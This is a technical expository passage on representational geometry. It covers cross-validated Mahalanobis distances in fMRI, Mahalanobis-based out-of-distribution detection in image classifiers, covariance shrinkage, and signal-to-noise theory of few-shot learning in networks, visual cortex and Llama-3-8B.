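The *cross-validated Mahalanobis distance*, or *crossnobis*, removes this bias by never multiplying a noise term by itself. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, describe it for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygenation in small cubes of brain tissue called *voxels*. The calculation has four steps:

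1. Divide the recordings into $M$ independent runs, and estimate the response to each stimulus separately in each run.
2. Estimate the noise covariance $\Sigma$ and multiply every response by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. Euclidean distances between the resulting patterns are Mahalanobis distances between the original ones.
3. For each run $m$, subtract one stimulus's pattern from the other's to get $\hat\delta_m$. Average the same difference over all the other runs to get $\hat\delta_{\sim m}$.
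4. Take the inner product of $\hat\delta_m$ and $\hat\delta_{\sim m}$, average over runs, and divide by the number of voxels $P$:

$$\hat d=\frac{1}{MP}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat\delta_m^\top\hat\delta_{\sim m}.$$

Each difference is the true difference $\delta$ plus noise, and the noise in one run is independent of the noise in the others. Every product that contains noise therefore averages to zero, which leaves $\delta^\top\delta/P$, the true squared distance per voxel.

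If the two means are identical, $\hat d$ consists only of inner products between independent noise vectors. These vectors are as likely to point in partly opposite directions as in partly similar ones, so the estimate is negative about half the time. Replacing negative values with zero would bring back the bias.

In the 4,096-dimensional example, the variance is 1 in every direction, so step 2 changes nothing. If the samples are split into two halves of 50 and the division by $P$ is omitted, the estimate has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.6. The ordinary squared distance has an expected value of 82 and a standard deviation of 1.8, so removing the bias reduces precision only a little.

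An unbiased zero point makes it possible to test whether two patterns differ. *Does Ipsilateral Remapping Following Hand Loss Impact Motor Control*, for example, treats crossnobis values significantly above zero as evidence that a brain region distinguishes between hand configurations. The test relies on independent runs. For a language model, this would mean that each document contributes activations to only one part of the data.

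Diedrichsen and colleagues also derive how the estimates vary. Estimates are noisier when the true distance is larger, and the estimates of two distances that share a stimulus tend to err in the same direction because both include that stimulus's noise. A table of 45 distances among ten stimuli therefore contains less information than 45 independent measurements would.

### Getting more from the same trials

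*Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (Caplette and Lippé, 2026) shows that, with two halves $A$ and $B$ of the data, the cross-validated squared Euclidean distance between two stimuli equals the average squared distance between one stimulus in $A$ and the other in $B$, minus the average squared distance between each stimulus in $A$ and itself in $B$. The subtracted term measures how far apart noise alone puts two averages of the same stimulus.

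This form leaves out the distances between different stimuli within the same half. Caplette and Lippé add these to the first average and call the result *generalized cross-validation*. An older method, *within-class correction*, uses single trials instead of halves. It subtracts the average distance between trials of the same stimulus from the average distance between trials of different stimuli. For squared Euclidean distance, this equals the ordinary squared distance minus an estimate of the bias derived above.

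All three estimators are unbiased when the noise is independent across trials. In the 4,096-dimensional example, their standard deviations are 2.6 for two-half cross-validation, 2.2 for the generalized version and 1.8 for within-class correction. Caplette and Lippé found a similar order. Their generalized version was slightly more reliable than ordinary cross-validation on magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields, and more accurate in simulations. Within-class correction was slightly more accurate still at intermediate noise levels. The advantage over crossnobis should be smaller with more runs, since ten runs of ten samples would reduce the standard deviation from 2.6 to 1.9.

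The generalized version assumes that responses to different stimuli have independent noise even within the same half, which holds if the halves are random. This assumption may fail in fMRI if the halves are separate runs. The blood response to a stimulus lasts up to 30 seconds and overlaps with the response to the next stimulus, so Diedrichsen and colleagues don't assume independence within a run. If two stimuli share noise, their distance within that run is too small, and including it would bias the result downwards.

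### Reliable distances can be wrong

*Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) uses simulations and four fMRI datasets to compare classification accuracy, correlation distance, and Euclidean or Mahalanobis distance. The continuous distances were substantially more reliable than classification accuracy. According to the paper, this is because accuracy changes in steps, since a classifier gets each test pattern either right or wrong, and because a shift of all the patterns between runs can move them across a boundary fitted earlier. Correcting for the noise covariance improved the reliability of every measure, and the paper recommends crossnobis over both accuracy and correlation distance.

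A biased measure can still be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements agree, as when the distance between the two identical groups is repeatedly measured as 9 units. Another example is the cross-validated correlation distance that Guggenmos and colleagues (2018) defined for MEG data, which they restricted to between 0 and 2 because it can produce extreme values. Caplette and Lippé found that its apparent reliability fell sharply without this restriction, because values cut off at 2 had been identical in every session.

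Correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns, also has a bias that cross-validation can't fully remove. Noise pulls correlations towards zero, so the distance is near 1 before a stimulus appears, when the recordings are mostly noise. It falls once the brain responds, even though responses to different stimuli are becoming easier to tell apart.

Neuroscientists often compare a whole table of distances with the tables that several computational models predict, a method called *representational similarity analysis*. The result then also depends on which people and stimuli the experiment happened to include. To estimate this uncertainty, one can use a *bootstrap*, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) show that resampling people and stimuli together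 counts the measurement noise three times. They correct the variance by combining it with the variances from resampling only people and only stimuli:

$$\hat\sigma^2=2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{people}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{stimuli}}\right)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}} .$$

If people, stimuli and noise each contribute a variance of 1, the correct total is 3. Resampling both people and stimuli gives 5, while resampling either one alone gives 2, because noise enters each time. The formula then gives $2(2+2)-5=3$. Schütt and colleagues checked the method on simulated data from deep networks and on resampled recordings from mice and people. This step is still necessary with crossnobis, since an unbiased distance for ten stimuli may be a poor guide to stimuli that weren't shown.

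### Comparing the scatter of two networks

Crossnobis treats scatter as noise to remove, but the scatter itself may differ between two brains or networks. Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks*, compare systems that give a distribution of responses to each input. For Gaussian responses, their main measure is the *2-Wasserstein distance*, the least effort needed to move one cloud of probability onto another:

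$$\mathcal W_2^2=\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2+\min_{U}\left\lVert\Sigma_i^{1/2}-\Sigma_j^{1/2}U\right\rVert_F^2,$$

where $U$ ranges over rotations and reflections. They average this over the inputs, and then rotate one network's whole activation space to make the total as small as possible, because the order of neurons is arbitrary.

Suppose two networks both place the means for two inputs 10 units apart. In one network, the responses to each input have a variance of 7 along the line between the means and 1 perpendicular to it. In the other, these variances are swapped. The means match, but the covariance term is $2(\sqrt7-1)^2\approx5.4$, so the networks are about 2.3 apart. Rotating one network's responses by 90 degrees would align the covariances but misalign the means. Duong and colleagues tested this kind of case with 99 artificial networks that had the same means but different covariances.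 Distances based on both means and covariances recovered how the networks differed, while distances based on only one of them did not.

They then applied the measure to recordings from the visual cortex of 31 mice. Differences between mice were larger in the covariances than in the means for striped patterns, but larger in the means for natural scenes. The formula doesn't subtract sampling noise from either term, so a limited number of trials may account for part of these differences.

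This problem doesn't arise for *variational autoencoders*, which encode each image as a Gaussian and output its mean and covariance directly. Duong and colleagues compared 1,800 of them and predicted each network's training settings from its nearest neighbours. Many of these predictions were more accurate when the distance between networks took the covariances into account.

### When a classifier is confident far from its data

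With enough samples, the uncertainty about the class means becomes negligible, but a classifier may still receive an input unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call such an input *out-of-distribution*. An obvious way to detect it is to look for low confidence, meaning a low probability for the chosen class. For two equally common Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, this probability depends only on the difference between two Mahalanobis distances:

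$$\log\frac{p_2}{p_1}=\tfrac12\left[D^2(x,\mu_1)-D^2(x,\mu_2)\right].$$

An input very far from both means can still be much closer to one than to the other. The two-class example from the first section, with means $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$, shows that a classifier can be very confident about an unfamiliar input.

| Input | Probability of the second class | Squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean |
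|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, halfway between the means | 50% | 0.6 |
| $(2,0)$, the second class mean | 76% | 0 |
| $(6,-4)$ | 99.99% | 32 |

The halfway point has an uncertain label, but it would be an ordinary member of either class. The point $(6,-4)$ has an almost certain label, although only about one in nine million members of the second class would lie at least that far from the class mean.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore score an input by its distance to the nearest class mean,

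$$M(x)=-\min_c\,(h-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma_W^{-1}(h-\hat\mu_c),$$

where $h$ is the activation of input $x$ and $\hat\Sigma_W$ is a single within-class covariance for all classes. The detector rejects inputs whose score falls below a threshold, which researchers often set so that it accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the detector would reject house numbers from SVHN. At the 95% threshold, using the network's confidence detected 32% of them and using the distance score detected 55%. ODIN, an earlier method that adjusts both the input and the network's output, detected 87%. Lee and colleagues raised the distance score's share to 92% by shifting each image slightly towards its nearest class, to 91% by instead combining scores from several layers, and to 96% by doing both. The layer weights came from a classifier trained on validation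 examples. Much of the 96% therefore doesn't come from the class means and covariance of the last layer.

They also found that assigning each image to the class at the smallest Mahalanobis distance was as accurate as using the network's own output, which they take as support for the Gaussian model. But classification accuracy mostly tests the boundaries between classes, while a detector depends on the outer edges of each class.

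### Inputs that are almost familiar

House numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Telling CIFAR-10 images from the similar photographs of CIFAR-100 is harder, and the plain distance often does worse than the network's confidence. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, explain this by splitting the squared distance along the eigenvectors of the covariance:

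$$D^2=\sum_k\frac{l_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $l_k$ is the deviation along eigenvector $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the variance there. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images had larger distances than familiar ones in the 120 directions of highest variance. In the remaining directions, the two sets had similar distances.

Those remaining directions add noise to the total. For a Gaussian, each contributes 1 on average with a variance of 2, so 500 of them contribute 500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. An unfamiliar image that adds 20 in the useful directions would therefore be hard to notice.

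The *relative Mahalanobis distance* subtracts the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the training data without labels:

$$D^2_{\text{rel}}(x,\mu_c)=(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}(h-\mu_c)-(h-\mu_G)^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}(h-\mu_G).$$

The within-class and total variances are equal along a direction in which the class means don't differ, so the two terms cancel. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

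| Network and task | Network's confidence | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 80.1 | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| Trained from scratch, DNA sequences | 66.5 | 53.1 | 69.0 |
| Vision transformer before fine-tuning, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | – | 67.2 | 79.9 |
| The same transformer after fine-tuning | 92.3 | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| BERT before fine-tuning, user requests | – | 75.5 | 92.0 |
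| BERT after fine-tuning, user requests | 97.0 | 97.9 | 97.6 |

The correction helps a lot before fine-tuning but makes little difference in most of the fine-tuned cases. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on labelled data removes much of the variation irrelevant to the classes. Better classification doesn't guarantee better detection. In the DNA experiment, the plain distance's AUROC peaked at 66% early in training and fell to 53%, while the network's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%.

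But if an input is strange only in a direction along which the class means don't differ, the cancellation removes the evidence that it is strange. This may be one reason the relative distance does worse than the plain one in some networks. Müller and Hein (2025) report in *Mahalanobis++* that a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet wrongly accepted 46% of unfamiliar images with the plain distance and 56% with the relative distance.

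### When the classes don't share a Gaussian

Müller and Hein studied why a detector based on the plain distance works well for some image classifiers and badly for others with similar accuracy. The detector assumes that every class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. In high dimensions, the activations of a Gaussian class have nearly equal lengths. For example, if a class has its mean at the origin and variance 1 in each of 1,024 dimensions, almost all lengths lie within 2 or 3 units of 32. In networks where the detector did badly, lengths varied much more than this, both within classes and between them.

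When classes differ in spread, a shared covariance is too wide for some and too narrow for others. If one class has a variance of 1 and another has 9, their average is 5. An input 4 units from the compact class's mean has a squared distance of 16 using that class's own variance, but only 3.2 using the average. In the networks that Müller and Hein examined, short activation vectors received small distances whether or not the input was familiar. Plain black images, which produce small activations, could therefore pass as familiar.

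Their remedy, *Mahalanobis++*, divides every activation by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. To check the effect on the shared covariance, they measured how far each class's variance deviates from the shared variance, averaging the squared relative deviation over directions. A value of 0.26 means a typical deviation of about 50%. The last two columns give the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, averaged over five datasets.

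| Network | Variance deviation | After normalization | Unfamiliar images accepted | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B16 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ViT-B16 (augreg) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |

Across 44 ImageNet models, normalization lowered the average share from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three networks that had failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images passed all 17 after normalization.

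The ViT in the table was trained with augreg, a recipe that combines data augmentation and regularization. Its activations already had the lengths a Gaussian predicts, so dividing by length only discarded information. A larger ViT trained the same way also did worse after normalization, as did a ResNet-50. Normalization therefore helps mainly by correcting a poor fit, and checking the lengths first would show whether a network is likely to need it.

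Even with normalization, the detectors accept about a third of unfamiliar images on average. Some of these aren't real mistakes, because most of the test datasets contain a few images that belong to ImageNet classes. On NINCO, a dataset cleaned of such images, the share of unfamiliar images that SwinV2-B accepted fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

### Estimating a covariance from too few samples

Crossnobis and Mahalanobis detection both use the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix. When there are no more samples than dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in some directions, so the inverse doesn't exist. With slightly more samples, the inverse exists but exaggerates some distances. If the true variance in a direction is 1 but the estimate is 0.1, as could happen in the hate-speech comparison, a squared distance in that direction becomes ten times too large.

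Diedrichsen and colleagues handle this with *shrinkage*, which mixes the estimate with a copy that keeps only its diagonal:

$$\tilde\Sigma=h\,\mathrm{diag}(\hat\Sigma)+(1-h)\,\hat\Sigma .$$

The diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate. As long as none of these is zero, any $h$ above 0 makes the result invertible. Take two samples from the two-class example, whose deviations always lie on one line. If the line is the ellipse's long axis, the estimate might be

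$$\hat\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}3.5&3.5\\3.5&3.5\end{pmatrix},$$

with a variance of 7 along the long axis and 0 along the short one. Diedrichsen and colleagues find that $h$ around 0.4 usually works well for fMRI. Here it changes the variances to 5.6 and 1.4, compared with true values of 7 and 1.

Shrinkage lowers accuracy when the covariance estimate is already good. Applying $h=0.4$ to the example's true covariance reduces the accuracy of the Fisher direction from 78% to 75%, which is still better than the 69% from the plain difference of means. In crossnobis, the expected value for identical means stays at zero under shrinkage because independent noise still cancels, but shrinkage changes the units in which the method measures real differences.

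Some implementations of Lee and colleagues' detector use a pseudoinverse instead, as *Igeood* (2022) describes. The pseudoinverse ignores every direction with zero estimated variance. In the two-sample example, an input could lie any distance from the mean along the short axis and still have a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although no training sample deviated in that direction.

Sharing one covariance among all classes is another way to get enough samples. ImageNet has over a million training images but only about 1,300 per class, and SwinV2-B's activations have 1,024 dimensions, so a separate covariance for each class would be very noisy. A shared covariance is precise but wrong for any class whose scatter differs from the average. Müller and Hein's normalization reduces that error by making the scatter more similar across classes.

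## Learning a new category from a few examples

Estimating a covariance takes many samples, but a new category may have only five labelled examples. A common approach to *few-shot learning* uses only the class means. It passes the examples through a frozen network trained on other categories, averages the activations for each new class, and labels further inputs with the nearest-class-mean rule. Within-class scatter still affects how often this rule fails, partly because an average of five activations can lie far from the true class mean.

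### Coatis and numbats

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, tested the rule on a ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories. They used it to classify images from every pair of 1,000 other categories. Average accuracy was 98.6% with five training images per category and 92.0% with one. The rule's accuracy was only about 66% on raw pixels and 56% in an untrained ResNet-50, so the high accuracy comes from the earlier training.

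The other classifiers tested did no better with so few examples. The 98.6% accuracy is for choosing between two categories, where guessing gives 50%. Choosing among all 1,000 would be much harder.

### The signal-to-noise formula

Sorscher and colleagues predict the error for each pair from the means and covariances of the two classes. Suppose a new activation comes from class $a$ and deviates from its class mean by $\delta$. The averages of $m$ examples miss the true means by $e_a$ and $e_b$, and $\Delta=\mu_a-\mu_b$ is the true difference of means. The rule is correct when the activation is closer to the average for $a$ than to the average for $b$. Half the difference between the two squared distances is

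$$\tfrac12\lVert\Delta\rVert^2+\tfrac12\left(\lVert e_b\rVert^2-\lVert e_a\rVert^2\right)+\Delta^\top\delta-\Delta^\top e_b+\delta^\top e_a-\delta^\top e_b ,$$

and the rule fails when this score is negative. In a space with many directions of scatter, the score is a sum of many small contributions, so its distribution is roughly Gaussian. Its mean divided by its standard deviation is then the *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), and the error for class $a$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds it. Keeping the largest terms gives

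$$\mathrm{SNR}_a=\frac12\;\frac{\dfrac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{v_a}+\dfrac1m\left(\dfrac{v_b}{v_a}-1\right)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{mD_a}+\dfrac{\Delta^\top\Sigma_b\Delta}{m\,v_a^2}+\dfrac{\Delta^\top\Sigma_a\Delta}{v_a^2}}} .$$

Here $v_a=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_a)$ is the total variance of class $a$, and its square root is the class radius in this theory. $D_a$ is the participation ratio of the class. The formula contains four geometric quantities:

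- The squared distance between the means, divided by $v_a$, is the signal. With equal variances, it is 2 divided by the CDNV.
- The difference in radius matters because a wider class has a noisier average. It adds $(v_b-v_a)/m$ to the expected difference between the squared distances.
- The dimension $D_a$ comes from the product $\delta^\top e_a$, whose variance is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_a^2)/m=v_a^2/(mD_a)$. If the scatter fills many directions, two independent deviations are nearly perpendicular and this product is small.
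- The overlap terms measure how much the classes scatter along the line between their means. The overlap for $b$ affects only the estimated mean, so it shrinks with $m$. The overlap for $a$ affects the new activation itself, so it doesn't.

The predictions closely matched the measured errors for the new ImageNet categories, even though the clouds of activations surely have more complicated shapes than the ellipsoids the formula assumes. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) explain in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* that an ellipsoid is a good enough approximation because the boundary depends only on the averages of the examples and so can't adapt to finer details of a class's shape.

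The formula uses each class's variance and dimension, which take far more than five examples to estimate. It can explain why a network is good at few-shot learning, but it can't predict the accuracy for a new category from five images alone.

### Ten dimensions or fifty

Suppose two classes each have a total variance of 1 and their means are 0.5 apart, so the normalized squared distance is 0.25. Suppose also that neither class varies along the line between the means. The rule would never make a mistake if it used the true means. But when each mean is estimated from five examples, the estimate is typically $\sqrt{1/5}\approx0.45$ away from the true mean, which is nearly the distance between the two true means.

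If each class scatters evenly in ten directions, the SNR is $0.125/\sqrt{1/50}=0.88$ and the error is about 19%. If the same total variance is spread evenly over 50 directions, the SNR is $0.125/\sqrt{1/250}=1.98$ and the error is about 2%. Neither the CDNV nor the directional CDNV reflects this difference. The CDNV is 8 in both cases because the means and the total variance are the same, and the directional CDNV is 0 in both.

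Without overlaps, the formula depends on the dimension and the number of examples only through their product, so one example in 50 dimensions gives the same 19% error as five examples in 10 dimensions.

This example assumes that each class scatters in its own directions. If both classes scatter in the same directions, the product $\delta^\top e_b$ also contributes noise, with variance $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_a\Sigma_b)/m$. The short formula omits this term, but the table includes it for the last two rows.

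| Scatter of each class | Total variance | Error with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 directions | 1 | 19% |
| 50 directions, same total variance | 1 | 2% |
| 50 directions, same variance per direction as in the first row | 5 | 35% |
| 10 directions, shared by both classes | 1 | 27% |
| 50 directions, shared by both classes | 1 | 8% |

As the third row shows, the effect of higher dimension depends on whether the total variance stays fixed. Spreading the same variance over more directions lowers the error, but adding new directions of variance to the existing ones raises it.

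Kishida's student course paper, *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, gives the full variance, including the random variation in $\lVert e_a\rVert^2$ and $\lVert e_b\rVert^2$. These terms shrink as $1/m^2$, so they matter mainly when examples are very few. For Gaussian scatter, including them raises the first two predicted errors in the table from 18.8% to 21.0% at ten dimensions, which hardly matters, and from 2.4% to 3.6% at 50 dimensions, an increase of half.

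### When one class is wider

Assigning a new activation to the class with the nearest average is biased when one class has more scatter than the other. The more scattered class has a noisier average, and this noise puts the average further from any new activation, just as it inflates measured distances between sample means. New members of the more scattered class therefore often end up closer to the other class's average.

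If the second class in the ten-dimensional example had a variance of 0.5 instead of 1, the error would be about 30% for the wider class and 1 or 2% for the narrower one. Sorscher and colleagues found an extreme case with two flowers. Given one training image of each flower, the rule recognized 87% of the prairie gentians but 44% of the plumbagos, which is worse than guessing.

The bias shrinks as $1/m$. With at least two examples per class, one could also estimate each class's variance and subtract $\hat v_c/m$ from the squared distances, although an estimate from two examples is very rough.

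### What remains with unlimited examples

As the number of examples grows, every term divided by $m$ disappears and the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{SNR}_a\;\to\;\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{2\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma_a\Delta}}=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\tilde V_{ab}}},$$

where $\tilde V_{ab}$ is the directional CDNV, the variance of class $a$ along the line between the means divided by their squared distance. In the two-class example from the first section, $\tilde V_{ab}=1$, so the SNR is 0.5 and the accuracy is 69%. More examples can't raise the accuracy of the nearest-mean rule any further. By then, however, there may be enough data to estimate the covariance, and the Fisher direction reaches 78%.

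In Kishida's simulations, the error with many examples fell well below the level the formula predicted. Kishida attributes this to a missing factor of $1/D$ in the overlap term, which doesn't divide the scatter among the $D$ directions it fills. The version above uses the actual variance along the line, so it already includes the factor.

### Bounds that don't assume a Gaussian

The formula can be wrong even with the true means if the scatter along the line isn't Gaussian. Suppose two means are 1 apart. Nine in ten members of a class lie 0.1 from their own mean, away from the other mean, and the tenth lies 0.9 toward it, past the halfway point. The variance along the line is 0.09, so the formula predicts an error of 4.8%, but the actual error is 10%.

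An upper bound on the error has to cover every distribution with the given variance. The early bounds used the ordinary CDNV. In *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) prove that the few-shot error on new classes is small if the activations for many training classes collapse tightly enough around their class means. Their proof assumes that the training classes and the new classes are drawn independently from the same distribution, which would be hard to defend for a network trained on animals and then applied to X-rays. They describe their bounds as typically loose.

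Luthra and colleagues give a bound that separates variance along the decision line from the error in the estimated means. For two classes with equal total variance and at least ten examples each, it is

$$\text{error}\;\le\;4\tilde V+\left(\sqrt{E_1}+\sqrt{E_2}+\sqrt{E_3}\right)^2,$$

$$E_1=\frac{4V^2+V}{m},\qquad E_2=\frac Vm,\qquad E_3=\frac{\Theta+2(m-1)V^2}{m^3}.$$

Here $V$ is the ordinary CDNV, and $\Theta$ measures how heavy the tails are, using the fourth power of the deviations. Everything after $4\tilde V$ comes from estimating the means and vanishes as $m$ grows. (When the variances differ, both parts also have a correction factor that approaches 1.)

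The factor of 4 comes from *Cantelli's inequality*. With known means, an activation is misclassified if its deviation towards the other class exceeds half the distance $d$ between the means. For any distribution with variance $\tilde Vd^2$ along the line, the probability of this is at most

$$\frac{\tilde Vd^2}{\tilde Vd^2+d^2/4}=\frac{4\tilde V}{1+4\tilde V}\le4\tilde V .$$

A two-valued distribution can reach the first expression exactly, so no bound based on the variance alone can replace the 4 with a smaller number. But the bound is far above the error for a typical class. With $\tilde V=0.04$, the bound is 16%, while a Gaussian class would have an error of 0.6%.

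The part of the bound that covers estimated means is often even looser, because it depends on the CDNV but not on the dimension. In the worked example with 50 dimensions, the CDNV is 8, and the bound drops below 50% only with about 760 examples per class. The signal-to-noise formula predicts an error near 2% with five examples per class.

Luthra and colleagues tested the bound on pairs of categories from mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet categories, using several published image networks. With a moderate number of examples, the bound was below 50%, whereas an earlier bound based on directional CDNV stayed above 50% and so did not guarantee better accuracy than guessing. With 100 classes instead of two, the bound on each class's error is the sum of 99 such terms, so the terms must average well below 1% for the bound to be useful.

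### Training without labels

Many image networks used for few-shot learning were trained without labels. *Self-supervised* methods train a network, for example, to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same image, or to fill in hidden parts of an image. These tasks don't directly reward the network for clustering its activations for all photographs of dogs around one point.

Luthra and colleagues trained networks with four such methods (SimCLR, VICReg, DINOv2 and MAE) for 1,000 epochs on mini-ImageNet and tracked both versions of CDNV. Directional CDNV started between about 0.5 and 2 and ended between about 0.03 and 0.125. Ordinary CDNV fell only modestly and sometimes rose for a while. Both measures divide by the squared distance between class means, so moving the means apart would by itself have lowered both by the same factor. The networks must therefore have reduced the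 scatter along the lines between class means much more than the scatter in other directions.

For Gaussian classes with known means, the error is 31% at a directional CDNV of 1, 8% at 0.125 and about 0.2% at 0.03. A self-supervised network can therefore become much better at separating classes while the activations within each class remain widely scattered.

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, show that this has to happen when training *whitens* the activations, which means giving them a total variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. Take two equally common classes in $r$ dimensions, with means $w$ and $-w$, and let $B=\lVert w\rVert^2$. The total covariance is the identity matrix, so the average within-class covariance is

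$$\Sigma_W=I-ww^\top .$$

Its trace is $r-B$, and the variance along $w$ is $1-B$. The squared distance between the means is $4B$. Averaged over the two classes, the measures are therefore

$$\tilde V=\frac{1-B}{4B},\qquad V=\frac{r-B}{2B}.$$

As $B$ approaches its maximum of 1, the directional measure goes to zero, but the ordinary measure can't fall below $(r-1)/2$. With $r=100$ and $B=0.9$, the directional measure is 0.028 and the ordinary measure is 55.

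Some self-supervised methods, including VICReg, encourage something close to whitening, so part of the persistent scatter comes from the training rule. Whitening also makes estimated means noisier because every extra dimension adds scatter, as in the third row of the table. In this example, the paper's few-shot bound for whitened activations drops below 50% only with about 250 examples per class.

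### Several labels for the same images

The same images can have several labels, such as size, colour and shape, and each label has its own difference between class means. Luthra and colleagues prove that if directional CDNV is small for two independent labels, their differences between class means must be nearly perpendicular.

Suppose shape and colour each have two equally common values, and the two differences of means have lengths $d_1$ and $d_2$ with an angle $\theta$ between them. Circles come in both colours, so colour contributes to the scatter within the class of circles. Along the line that separates the shapes, the two colours differ by $d_2\cos\theta$ on average, which adds a variance of at least $d_2^2\cos^2\theta/4$ within the more scattered of the two shape classes. The directional CDNV of that class for shape, $\tilde V_1$, can't be smaller than this variance divided by $d_1^2$,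 so

$$|\cos\theta|\le\frac{2d_1}{d_2}\sqrt{\tilde V_1}.$$

If the two distances are equal and $\tilde V_1=0.03$, the angle is at least 70 degrees. The bound weakens when colour separates the classes much less than shape does, since a small colour difference adds little scatter whatever its direction.

To test the result, Luthra and colleagues generated small images that varied independently in colour, background, shape and size, and trained ResNet-18 networks on them without labels. Before training, the differences between class means for different labels pointed in fairly similar directions. During training, the typical cosine between these differences fell close to zero. A network can therefore support few-shot learning of several properties at once, with little interference between them.

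Real labels are rarely independent. Most vertebrates with feathers can fly and most without them can't, so a network that represents both properties accurately can't put them in perpendicular directions. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues account for this in their whitened analysis by adding the correlation between the labels to the bound on the cosine.

### Visual cortex and image networks

Two systems may reach the same few-shot accuracy in different ways, for example one through distant class means and the other through high-dimensional scatter within classes. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025) used the signal-to-noise formula to compare how the human brain and image networks reach their accuracy.

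Their fMRI data came from eight people who each saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs, typically three times. To reduce measurement noise and include more categories, they trained a network to predict each voxel's response to an image, then used its predictions for roughly a million pairs of ImageNet categories. They computed the average signal, dimension and overlap for brain areas from V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, to higher areas that respond to objects and scenes. They did the same for the layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50, using broader categories such as food and vehicles. Their version of the formula includes the term for shared directions of scatter.

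| Correlation with SNR | Normalized distance between means | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of visual cortex | 0.48 | −0.25 |
| First half of network layers | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.40 |

In the cortex, higher SNR went with greater distance between means, although dimension tended to fall. Most of the improvement in SNR came between the image and areas V1 and V2. In higher areas, the effects of increasing distance and decreasing dimension largely cancelled out. In the networks, the improvement through the early and middle layers came mainly from increases in dimension. In the last layers, distance increased and dimension fell, as in the cortex.

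Sorscher and colleagues had found the same switch in their networks. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer saw within-class spread fall sharply, also in the late layers.

"Distance" here means the squared distance divided by the within-class variance. It rises when the means move apart or when the within-class variance shrinks, so the comparison can't show which happens in the cortex. SNR is computed from the distance and the dimension, so some correlation with them follows from its definition. The contrast between the cortex and the networks is more informative than either set of correlations alone.

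The measurement method may explain part of the contrast. Each voxel averages over a large population of neurons, which lowers the dimension that fMRI can detect. No category exceeded 30 dimensions in any area, and the average was only about 4 in two of the higher areas. Using the measured responses instead of the predicted ones lowered the SNR but did not change the overall pattern.

Sorscher and colleagues analysed recordings of single neurons responding to 64 artificial objects in two areas of the macaque visual system, V4 and the later inferotemporal cortex. With five examples, accuracy rose from 69% in V4 to 84% in inferotemporal cortex, compared with 80% for AlexNet and 93% for ResNet-50 on the same images. Dimension was lowest in V4 and then rose, whereas St-Yves and colleagues found no such rise in humans. The studies differ in species, brain areas and type of recording, so the cause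 of this discrepancy is unclear.

The macaque result probably isn't due to recording too few neurons. Sorscher and colleagues show that recording $M$ randomly chosen neurons divides the SNR by about $\sqrt{1+D/M}$, where $D$ is the dimension with unlimited neurons. They estimate $D$ at about 12 for inferotemporal cortex, so recording only 168 neurons would lower the SNR by 3 or 4%.

### Concepts in Llama-3-8B

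The formula is not specific to images. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies it to few-shot classification of concept categories, using activations from various layers of Llama-3-8B, and confirms that it also applies to text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors. The paper also reports geometric properties, and layer-to-layer changes in them, that are unique to language models.

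The formula's assumptions may hold less well for language models than for image networks. In some language models, a few coordinates have much larger magnitudes than the rest. If one coordinate holds 90% of a class's variance, the participation ratio is only about 1.2. The score then depends mostly on the product of two numbers in that coordinate, and its distribution may not be close to Gaussian. Rescaling the coordinates first would help, but it would also change the distances between the means.

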